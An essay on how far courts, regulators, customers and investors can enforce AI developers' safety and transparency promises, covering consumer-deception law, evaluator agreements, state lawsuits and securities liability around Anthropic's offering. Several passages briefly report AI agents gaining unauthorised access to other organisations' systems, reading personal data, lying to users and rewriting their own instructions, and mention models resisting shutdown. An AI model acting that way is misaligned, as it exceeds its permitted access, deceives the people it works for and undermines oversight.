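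The critics' claim that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring is weaker. OpenAI disbanded one of the four in 2024, before the restructuring, and elsewhere on the same page the critics say the teams were dissolved over roughly two years. They also say that the memorandum requires the non-profit to staff its safety committee properly. It contains no such duty, though the non-profit can demand reasonable staff and resources from the company.

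The critics' complaints about conflicts of interest are more serious. They point to a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed about two months after the memorandum with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another director had personal stakes. That might not breach any term, because OpenAI promised "robust" conflict-of-interest policies without specifying what they must forbid. The critics learned about these dealings partly from documents in Musk's lawsuit, which made OpenAI more transparent even though it failed in court.

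The critics also report that the attorney general's office is investigating the Hugging Face attack. Under the memorandum, the attorney general already has regular access to OpenAI's senior staff, and both sides have accepted a court, though this doesn't guarantee that an investigation will produce results.

### What outsiders can ask of a public benefit corporation

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies that name a public purpose in their founding documents. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, the public mostly can't hold them to that purpose.

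Directors of an ordinary Delaware public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated purpose. Delaware law does not set how much weight each should get. The directors generally meet this duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that a sensible person could approve. A board that released a model without a system card could easily say it had considered the public and decided that speed mattered more.

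Customers, employees and the public cannot sue over the balance, even if the company's conduct harms them. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can. When OpenAI restructured, the non-profit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which values the whole company at about $500 billion and a 2% holding at about $10 billion. For companies listed on a stock exchange, $2 million in shares is enough, so going public makes such a lawsuit much easier to bring.

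The reporting duty is weak too. Delaware requires public benefit corporations to report on their public purpose at least every two years, but only to shareholders, unless their founding documents require more. California got stronger terms from OpenAI, which must issue public reports every year. Its directors must also ignore shareholders' profits when they decide questions of safety and security, rather than balance those profits against the public purpose as they ordinarily would.

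A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Delaware has let a simple majority of shareholders do this since 2020. xAI, a Nevada benefit corporation, dropped the status in 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. Few outsiders noticed until CNBC reported it more than a year later. OpenAI would find this harder because it would need the non-profit's approval to remove the mission and would have to notify California beforehand.

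### An evaluator with the right to publish

Anthropic has tried a different kind of agreement, with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models and reports its findings to the public. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets. METR would examine that material and publish its own conclusions.

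EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories the two sides set in advance. Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories. According to Neely's *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

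Without this right, Anthropic could use its power to redact much like a veto. If it removed the evidence behind an unfavourable conclusion, readers might think METR had none. METR can now tell readers that something important is missing, and Anthropic would have to defend the redaction.

METR has already published an unwelcome conclusion, though perhaps not under exactly these terms. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from the review, which sounds much broader than a fixed list of categories. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything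 and whether METR's findings depended heavily on what was removed.

The public still can't enforce the agreement, because only Anthropic and METR are parties to it. If Anthropic tried to suppress a finding, telling the press would probably be quicker and more effective for METR than suing. That threat depends on METR being willing to lose its access. METR is in a fairly good position to take that risk, since it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

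OpenAI's first agreements with outside evaluators show how a public promise can become narrower when a company turns it into a contract. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic by giving independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because each evaluator gets only the access its study needs.

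Apollo's terms are nevertheless fairly precise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request removals just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

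## When is a broken promise unlawful deception of consumers?

A regulator that accuses a company of deception doesn't need a contract. Consumer protection law covers blog posts and advertisements that create no contractual rights, because people use them to choose products. The regulator also doesn't have to show that a customer read the promise and lost money as a result, which the passengers who sued Northwest and JetBlue failed to show.

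The main US law against deceiving consumers is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Only the FTC can enforce it. Most states have similar laws. Their attorneys general enforce these laws, and customers can often sue under them too.

### The federal test

In a letter to Congress that still guides its work, the FTC (1983) explained that it considers conduct deceptive if it meets three conditions:

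1. The company makes a claim, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead people. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone actually fell for it.
2. It would mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. If the company is addressing a particular group, such as doctors, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand it.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

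A company isn't responsible for every misunderstanding. The FTC's example is the customer who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a practice can be deceptive even if it misleads only "a significant minority of reasonable consumers".

Silence is usually lawful. The FTC wrote that not all omissions are deceptive, "even if providing the information would benefit consumers". Leaving something out becomes deceptive when it makes what the company did say misleading. A developer that has never mentioned its safety tests can therefore generally keep quiet about them, but one that advertises its tests can't leave out the fact that the model failed. (The FTC can also act against "unfair" practices that cause substantial harm, but that is a separate test and needs evidence of the harm.)

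Companies must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim when they make it. The FTC applied this rule to Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found it 53% accurate on general text, little better than a coin toss. A developer that tells customers it has tested a model for dangerous capabilities would likewise need records of those tests.

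### From a voluntary promise to a $5 billion penalty

The FTC's case over Facebook's privacy settings is the best-known example of the agency acting against a company for breaking a promise it didn't have to make. No general federal law required Facebook to let users keep their information private, but Facebook told them they could. In December 2009 it changed the site and made some of that information public, including friend lists that users had chosen to hide. The FTC charged Facebook with deception, and in 2012 the company accepted an order that imposed no fine but banned it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required outside audits for 20 years.

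In 2019 the FTC accused Facebook of violating that order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue.

The FTC generally can't fine a company the first time it breaks Section 5. It can demand changes and sometimes a payment, and it can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company later breaks the resulting order. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's quickest way to recover customers' money in court. DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer, settled with the FTC for $193,000.

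A large AI developer could easily afford a first settlement of that size. In the earlier inequality, *S* is small for a first offence but could be enormous for a second. The order matters most because it turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But if a company never promises anything, the FTC has no promise to compare with its conduct.

### Telling a claim from a boast

The main exception is puffery, meaning exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. The FTC generally ignores puffery, but it considers the whole advertisement when deciding whether a claim qualifies. One company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that nobody would take the phrase literally. The FTC agreed that the phrase need not be taken literally, but ruled that, alongside the company's other inflated claims, it would still make buyers think the antenna was better than others.

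These three statements by AI developers show the range:

| Statement | Kind | Could anyone prove it false? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5's blocking safeguards "do not covertly change model responses" (Anthropic) | Factual claim | Yes, from Anthropic's records |
| "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers" (xAI, about Grok) | Borderline | Possibly, if xAI filtered the answers |
| "Meet your thinking partner" (Anthropic, about Claude) | Puffery | No |

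Bilal Sayyed, a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, argues in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) that "thinking partner" and "truth-seeking AI companion" are puffery because they are aspirations nobody could disprove. He is right about "truth-seeking", which describes an aim. "Unfiltered" is harder to dismiss as puffery. In February 2025, users discovered that xAI had instructed Grok to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. A reasonable customer could take "unfiltered" to mean that there are no such instructions. The FTC would probably need a survey to show how many people read it this way.

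Consumer deception laws can cover what a company says about its conduct as well as its products. In the 1990s Nike defended its treatment of workers at its overseas factories in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued under the state's consumer laws. In 2002 California's Supreme Court ruled that such statements could be commercial speech, which gets less constitutional protection, because Nike was addressing potential customers about its own business. The parties settled for $1.5 million before any court decided whether the statements were true. An AI developer that defends its safety record in a blog post is doing something very similar.

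### Was the hidden limit on Fable 5 deceptive?

No regulator or court has ruled on Anthropic's hidden limit. A deception claim is plausible under the FTC's test, though it would be hard to show that the limit mattered to enough customers.

The FTC judges the overall impression a statement gives, including how one sentence affects the meaning of the next. Anthropic could defend each sentence of its launch announcement separately, since its assurance about notices covered only the three safeguards listed there, but the promise to discuss "each" new safeguard made that list look complete.

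Anthropic's best reply is that it disclosed the fourth safeguard in the system card. But correcting a misleading impression in a less prominent place doesn't always work. Litton, a microwave oven maker, advertised a survey of independent technicians and disclosed in small print that it covered only those at agencies Litton had authorised. The FTC found the disclosure inadequate because it contradicted the impression the headline gave. The FTC did accept another small-print note, that the technicians serviced Litton and one other brand, because the qualification had "only limited relevance". In a different case, the FTC excused a possibly misleading headline about a contest because nobody could enter without reading the text that corrected it.

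Customers didn't have to read the system card before paying for Claude, so Anthropic couldn't rely on the contest case. It would do better to argue that its limit, like Litton's second note, was a minor qualification, because it expected the limit to affect very little traffic. But the limit was significant for a customer building language models.

The FTC would also consider the card's audience. AI researchers know what a system card is, and readers of this one soon found the passage. This helps Anthropic, because the FTC expects more of expert readers. But even an expert couldn't tell from the card which answers Anthropic had weakened.

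Materiality is the hardest element to prove. A lawyer or a teacher would have bought Fable 5 even if they had known about the limit. But some AI safety researchers were reluctant to use it once they knew, which is good evidence that the limit mattered to them. The FTC also usually presumes that information about a product's performance is material. Anthropic would probably answer that it wrote the announcement for everyone and that the limit affected very few customers. The FTC would have a stronger case if it could define the audience as people who build AI.

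Switching to a visible fallback two days later wouldn't undo a violation, because under the FTC's approach a company can break the law even if the customer later learns the truth. But the switch would give the agency less reason to spend money on a case.

xAI's broken honesty threshold raises almost the opposite problem. The contradiction is obvious, unless one accepts the company's explanation that coding models didn't count. But few people choosing a coding model had probably read the framework. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material because companies advertise what they think customers care about. That reasoning suits an advertisement better than a policy document written mostly for governments and researchers. (California's SB 53 has its own ban on certain false statements about catastrophic risk.)

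### The FTC's draft policy on steering AI

Three weeks after the Fable 5 dispute, the FTC proposed a policy that would cover much of what Anthropic had done, though the agency's main concern was political. The FTC (2026) announced on 1 July that its commissioners had voted 2–0 to seek comments on the proposal. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wanted to hear about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". President Trump had ordered the agency to explain how Section 5 applies to state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs", and the FTC singled out Colorado's AI law.

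The FTC's draft policy statement starts from the idea that AI companies have led customers to expect the best answer a system can give. In its central sentence, quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, the FTC considers companies likely to deceive if they steer outputs "toward unexpected objectives" and away from what users want without an adequate disclaimer. The FTC generally doesn't object to honest mistakes caused by the technology, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). A company can avoid the problem with a prominent disclosure, but a disclosure in the terms of service isn't enough.

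Read literally, this describes the Fable 5 limit very well. Sayyed notes that a company's motive is no defence to deception, so Anthropic couldn't rely on its good intentions. The draft exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the Constitution doesn't protect, but a hidden reduction in help with AI research doesn't obviously fall under either exemption.

Sayyed objects that these exemptions don't follow from deception law. An undisclosed safety limit steers users away from their goals just as much as a hidden political slant does. The difference has to come from what consumers expect, and Sayyed argues that the FTC produced too little evidence of those expectations. Its main figure was that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. But people might rely on AI this way while fully expecting developers to balance accuracy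 against safety and the law.

The free-speech objection goes further. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), those two digital rights groups and a third, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, asked the FTC to withdraw the draft. They argue that developers express judgments, much as editors do, when they choose what a model learns and how it behaves, and that the FTC can't decide whether an answer is accurate enough without judging its content. They compare this to the agency requiring a newspaper to print a disclaimer whenever it thought the paper had put ideology above accuracy. Most of the FTC's examples of bad steering also concern ideas the Trump administration dislikes, such as "equity".

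A lawyer for the conservative Washington Legal Foundation made a similar argument in *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional "Ideological Bias" Proposal* (2026), warning against a "Federal Truth Commission".

This objection is strong against officials deciding whether an AI system's account of history is biased, but much weaker against a rule that a developer must not secretly give customers a worse model than it advertised. A court can decide whether a company broke that rule without deciding whether any of the model's answers were true. The three groups accept this point and support FTC action over false marketing claims. They also think the government could lawfully require some factual disclosures, such as the standing instructions a company gives its model.

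The courts haven't settled how far free-speech rights protect AI outputs. In 2024 the Supreme Court recognised that social media companies express themselves when they choose which posts to show, but it didn't decide the question for AI. The FTC's draft policy statement couldn't settle it either, because even a final version would only explain how the agency intends to apply Section 5. The FTC would still have to prove each case.

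### Subpoenas for OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC's current investigation could eventually test some of this. *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the agency confirmed the investigation on 30 September and that the investigation also covers other AI companies. The confirmation came a day after technology leaders signed the White House accord (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately replied to the Associated Press.

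Two weeks later the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies had also received such demands, but the FTC didn't name them.

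The FTC hasn't accused either company of breaking the law or published a legal theory. In a 50-page subpoena to each company, it requested records of security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and documents about privacy policies. The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew, since those materials would be of little use if it wanted to know only whether the models were dangerous.

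Investors have their own legal remedies if a company misleads them. Anthropic told prospective investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. It had also warned them that it would probably face more government scrutiny than its competitors. Curi suggests that the FTC's focus on Anthropic appears to support that prediction, but the evidence is thin because OpenAI received a subpoena of the same length and the FTC plans to send more.

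Even if the FTC never brings a case, the investigation makes breaches easier to detect. Anthropic's internal records might show whether anyone had warned that customers would feel deceived by the hidden limit. The public may never see those records, since the FTC usually keeps what it collects confidential unless it sues.

### Nine states against OpenAI

States have moved faster than the FTC. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. That month, a coalition of attorneys general asked the company for information on a wide range of topics, and OpenAI promised to cooperate, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). In October, eight more states sued: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia.

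Unlike the FTC, these attorneys general can seek fines for a first violation under many state consumer laws. Iowa allows up to $40,000 per violation, and a court may be able to count thousands of violations when a product has millions of users. States often follow federal standards for what is deceptive. Under Florida's consumer statute, for instance, judges must give great weight to how the FTC and federal courts interpret Section 5.

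In the October suits, the states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, coaches people to hurt themselves or others, and pretends to be compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. Most of these allegations are about harm. The one closest to a broken promise is that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, as Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports.

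"Adequate" is a vague word, and OpenAI could say it considered its testing adequate. Under the FTC's standard, though, a company can be liable for an opinion it doesn't honestly hold. The states would have a much stronger case if they found emails in which staff told managers that the testing was too rushed to be reliable. Without such evidence, they would do better to find a specific claim about a test and show that OpenAI never ran that test.

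OpenAI answered that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It has added a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards, and the alleged incidents may all predate it. The watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections don't work as intended. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) quotes company spokesperson Drew Pusateri as wanting rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

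The states also accuse OpenAI of creating agents that hacked into other companies, lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions. Much of this closely resembles what OpenAI had disclosed about its own models between July and September, so its openness gave the states material for a lawsuit. That looks more like a disclosure penalty than any headline does. OpenAI would have fared worse if it had been caught hiding the incidents, but some of them might never have become public.

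The suits are at an early stage, and it is too soon to know what they will cost. In August Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media. A payment that large would hurt even OpenAI. But the size of the settlement reflects harm to children, and a state that could show only a late or missing safety report would have a far weaker claim.

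### A suit built on the companies' own warnings

In November several non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

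California's main law on the subject bans business practices that are "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent". Because the law covers unfair practices, the groups don't have to prove that anyone lied. They can argue that the companies told the truth about the danger and carried on regardless. The groups would have fewer statements to quote in support of this argument if executives had publicly dismissed the risk.

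The groups' first difficulty is that, since 2004, private parties have had to show that a practice cost them money or property before they could sue under this law. Marc Kasky, who didn't claim any personal loss, sued Nike before that change. In 2023 California's Supreme Court ruled that an organisation may qualify if it had to divert staff time to counter the practice it is challenging, and Public Citizen could try to use that ruling. Even then, a judge seems unlikely to halt research at five of the world's largest AI developers under a general law about business conduct.

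A narrower case would be easier to win. If a developer promised to tell users whenever it switched models and then didn't, a court could order it to start telling them.

### Europe's rule on codes of conduct

European Union law deals with broken voluntary promises more directly. Under Article 6(2)(b) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a company misleads consumers if it breaks a commitment in a code of conduct that it has agreed to follow, provided that:

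- the commitment "is not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified"
- the company tells people in its marketing or sales that it is bound by the code
- the breach is likely to lead an average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made

The first condition is close to the first two parts of the four-part test. One promise in the Seoul commitments, to publish a safety framework before the February 2025 summit, would probably qualify, but a promise to work on "society's greatest challenges" plainly wouldn't. The directive also bans companies from claiming to have signed a code when they haven't, whether or not the claim affects anyone's decision.

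Under the second condition, a developer that breaks a pledge violates this rule only if it has mentioned the pledge to customers. Advertising the pledge therefore creates a legal risk, which developers can easily avoid by not telling customers about it.

It is also unclear whether a developer's own safety framework counts as a code of conduct. The directive defines a code as an agreement or set of rules for "traders who undertake to be bound". That sounds like a document for a whole industry, but the directive also allows a single company to be responsible for a code. If a court decided that a framework didn't qualify, it could apply another part of the same article, which bans false information about the extent of a company's commitments.

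The third condition would probably defeat most cases about AI safety. European courts interpret a consumer's decision broadly enough that it can include entering a shop, but a consumer group would still have to persuade a judge that the average person picks a chatbot partly because its maker signed an international safety pledge. The directive also protects only people acting outside their work, so it wouldn't have helped most of the programmers and researchers who complained about Fable 5.

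National authorities enforce the rule, and consumers can seek compensation or cancel a contract. When authorities in several countries act together, the maximum fine they can impose must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in those countries.

The EU has recently gone further for climate promises. Since September 2026, a company that advertises a future environmental target misleads consumers unless it has published a detailed, realistic plan for reaching it and has an independent expert check its progress regularly. This rule applies to an airline that advertises lower emissions by 2035, but not to an AI developer that advertises safer models by 2028.

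## Can investors enforce what a developer says about safety and openness?

Investors can sue for far more than customers can, because a misleading statement may affect the value of every share they bought. A subscriber who received secretly weakened answers from Fable 5 for two days might have recovered about $13 for breach of contract. In November 2026 Anthropic and some of its shareholders sold 980 million shares to the public. If false safety claims had inflated the price, and the shares then fell to $10 below what those buyers paid because the truth came out, the buyers could together claim up to $9.8 billion.

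Securities law punishes false statements, and a promise is not false merely because it was later broken. If a developer tells investors that it will test every model and drops the policy a year later, the investors generally have a claim only if the developer never intended to follow the policy or hid the change.

### Two ways to sue

Fraud law protects investors even in private companies. In April 2025, US prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares, accused the founder of Nate, a private shopping start-up, of raising more than $42 million by falsely claiming that AI completed purchases when human workers were making them.

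A public offering adds a second kind of liability. The company must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus for buyers. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement contained a false statement of material fact when it took effect, or left out a fact needed to keep the rest from being misleading. The company is liable even if it made an honest mistake.

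| | Claim over the offering document | Fraud claim |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Those in the registration statement | Almost any public statement that investors would rely on |
| Company's state of mind | Irrelevant | Investors must prove intent or recklessness |
| Cause of the loss | The company pays less if it proves that something else lowered the price | Investors must prove that the deception caused their loss |
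| Who can sue | People who can trace their shares to that offering | People who bought or sold while the deception affected the price |
| Deadline | One year after discovery, and three after the offering at most | Two years after discovery, and five after the violation at most |

Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable under Section 11, but they have a defence if they reasonably investigated the claims. This gives them a financial reason to check a safety claim before publication, which outsiders rarely have with a blog post. The SEC doesn't verify the claims for them. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the agency has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

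Investors can base a fraud claim on statements in a system card or an interview, but such a claim is much harder to prove. Under a 1995 law, they must set out facts that strongly suggest intent or recklessness before they can demand internal records. They may need a leak or a whistleblower to get those facts.

Investors can bring either claim as a group. Someone with 50 shares wouldn't hire a lawyer over a $500 loss, but one lawsuit can cover everyone who bought shares. Investors may lose this option, because in September 2025 the SEC stopped holding up offerings over clauses that force shareholders into private arbitration.

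### Values and facts in court

*Singh v. Cigna* shows how little investors can do to enforce a company's statements about its values. Cigna, a health insurer, wrote in its annual reports that it had "established policies and procedures" to comply with the law, and it published a code of ethics about acting with integrity. In January 2016 regulators barred it from enrolling new customers in some of its government-funded plans because of serious compliance failures. Shareholders sued for fraud. In 2019 the federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of their case, ruling that the statements were too generic for investors to rely on. It called the statements in the code of ethics "a textbook example of puffery", meaning empty praise of the kind consumer law tolerates.

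The same court had been much more receptive in 2014 to investors in JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar panel maker. The company's offering document described its pollution-control equipment and the teams that monitored its waste around the clock, but left out serious pollution problems that were already occurring. The court let the investors' lawsuit proceed because such a detailed description could make investors think the measures were working.

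Specific safety claims have also cost companies money after fatal accidents. An explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 people in April 2010. Massey had told investors that its injury rate was lower than the industry average, and shareholders alleged that the figures were false. A judge refused to dismiss their case in 2012, and the case later settled for $265 million. An AI developer that publishes how often its model resists shutdown makes a similar kind of claim, because someone can check the number.

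BP's shareholders had less success with a claim about hidden risk. After earlier accidents, BP had told investors about a new system for managing safety across its operations. The system didn't cover rigs owned by contractors, such as Deepwater Horizon, which exploded two weeks after the Massey disaster. A judge let part of the case proceed, but in 2015 an appeals court refused to let people who had bought shares before the explosion sue as a group over the understated risk, since some of them might have bought even if they had known the risk. People who bought after the explosion, when BP was understating the size of the oil spill, could sue together and settled for $175 million.

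If an AI developer exaggerated its safeguards and its model then caused a disaster, its shareholders would be in much the same position as those who owned BP before the explosion. They might do better suing over an offering document, because that claim doesn't usually depend on what each buyer would have done knowing the truth.

### When a generic statement props up the price

In most fraud cases, investors also have to show that they relied on the false statement. Few of them read company reports, so courts let them presume that the market price reflected what the company said and that anyone who paid that price relied indirectly on the statement. The company can defeat this presumption by showing that its statement did not affect the price.

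In *Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System*, the bank tried to show that its statements to investors had not affected its share price. It had told them that "integrity and honesty are at the heart of our business" and that it had extensive procedures for handling conflicts of interest. Its shares fell sharply in 2010, when the SEC accused it of misleading clients about an investment that another client had helped design and was betting against. The shareholders argued that the earlier statements had kept an inflated price from falling, not that they had raised it.

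If a bank's share price stays at $100 after it praises its own integrity, then drops to $87 when the public learns of a scandal, shareholders would infer that the praise had kept the price $13 higher. In a case against Goldman Sachs, the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that this inference is weaker when the original statement is generic and the later news is specific. Judges must consider that mismatch when they decide whether shareholders can sue as a group, but the company still has to persuade them that its statement didn't affect the price. In 2023 the appeals court applied the ruling and decided that the shareholders could not sue Goldman as a group.

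The mismatch in specificity would be large if an AI developer had said "we are committed to safety" and a newspaper then revealed that it had skipped a test of whether its model could help with biological weapons. The mismatch would almost disappear if the developer had said "we ran this test on every model we released".

Anthropic's shareholders could argue that safety is central to what they bought, so even the company's general statements about safety affect the share price. That argument has some force, but Goldman's investors could say much the same about trust in a bank. Evidence that large customers chose Claude because of a particular safety claim would help Anthropic's shareholders more.

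### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement on 1 June 2026 and published the first version on 26 October. It priced the offering at $83 a share on 18 November, the day the registration statement took effect (Anthropic, 2026). Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion and that the shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading.

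OpenAI has started the same process, announcing a confidential filing on 8 June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO* reports that the company announced the filing because it expected a leak, and that it hadn't decided when to sell shares. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a registration statement by early December, so investors have no offering document to sue over. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have had public shareholders for years, and fraud law already covers what they tell the market about AI.

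A court would probably treat much of what Anthropic says about its character like Cigna's code of ethics. On the cover of its prospectus, the company describes its legal structure as "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". The founders' letter, quoted in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), calls the company "a deeply values-driven organization". A shareholder would find it very hard to prove either statement false.

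Anthropic's statement about its safety framework is much easier to check. In its first amendment, on 2 November, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the framework's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Meeting that definition would trigger extra safety rules (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If that wording stayed in the final version and Anthropic's staff had already concluded that the company met the definition, "may imminently" would be misleading.

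Three days after that amendment, the evaluator METR wrote that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July. METR may have applied a different threshold, and "plausibly" falls well short of proof, but a shareholder's lawyer would look for this kind of outside evidence.

In 2024, Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid $350 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit over describing a risk as hypothetical after it had become real. In March 2018, Google had found a flaw that exposed private data from its social network, Google+. It kept quiet, and Alphabet told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. An appeals court revived the shareholders' fraud case in 2021, although it rejected their claims over general statements about privacy. The case came close to enforcing transparency itself, because the shareholders were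 suing over a problem the company had chosen to hide.

Anthropic seems to have learned from such cases. It warned that inadequate safety measures could lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", all of which it had already experienced by October, but it also described several of those events. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and that one of these models had read someone's personal information. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the company's fight with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm". Investors would struggle to argue that Anthropic had hidden these problems.

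According to Mills, Anthropic's disclosure about the four models also included a claim that it had found no evidence that they pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. If that claim was wrong because Anthropic's own records held such evidence, buyers would have to show that the error mattered to a reasonable investor, but not that anyone meant to conceal the evidence. The company had already walked back part of its explanation of hacking incidents in a letter to Congress, and a similar mistake in a registration statement could be far more expensive.

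Anthropic has more freedom to change its safety framework, which Anthropic (2026) calls "voluntary". A description of the policy that was accurate in November doesn't become false because the company weakens the policy in March. Investors would need to show that Anthropic was already planning the change when it gave the description, and misled them by not disclosing it.

Investors also can't easily stop such a change by voting. The founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a separate trust generally elects a majority of the board. Anthropic warned investors that they might find it difficult to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Lawsuits therefore matter more at Anthropic than at most listed companies. A shareholder who thinks the board is balancing profit and public benefit badly can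 try to sue under Delaware law, but a claim over a false statement is much easier to define.

### Cases about AI so far

Regulators and shareholders have mostly challenged exaggerated claims about what AI can do. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had lied about using AI. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed company, had misled investors about its system for taking drive-through orders, most of which needed human help. The agency imposed no fine, partly because Presto was in poor financial shape.

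In 2023, a federal judge in Ohio let shareholders of Upstart, which uses AI to assess borrowers, pursue claims that the company had overstated its model's ability to adapt to a changing economy. The judge dismissed claims based on some vaguer praise of the model. Apple's shareholders sued in June 2025, alleging that the company had misled them about how soon it could add advanced AI to its assistant, Siri.

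These cases suggest that courts will treat a false claim about AI much like any other false claim, but none involved a developer's promise to evaluate dangerous capabilities or publish the results. As of early December 2026, no shareholder appears to have sued Anthropic over its safety statements. This is unsurprising, since its offering was recent and buyers made money on the first day.

### Losses that don't count

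Under Section 11, investors who sue over a false offering document can recover no more than the amount by which the share price has fallen below the offer price. Suppose one investor bought an Anthropic share in the offering for $83 and another bought one the next day for $97. If a safety scandal cut the price to $60 and both sued then, each could recover at most $23, although the second had lost $37. If the scandal instead cut the price from $110 to $85, neither could recover anything under Section 11, even if the prospectus was plainly false.

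Damages in an investor suit don't cover harm to anyone else. If a developer secretly skipped a safety test and launched early, its profits might rise, and shareholders would have nothing to sue over unless the truth came out and the share price fell. People injured by the model would need a different kind of lawsuit. When an investor suit succeeds, the company usually pays from its own funds or insurance, and the executives who approved the false statement may pay nothing. Current shareholders therefore bear much of the cost of compensating earlier buyers.

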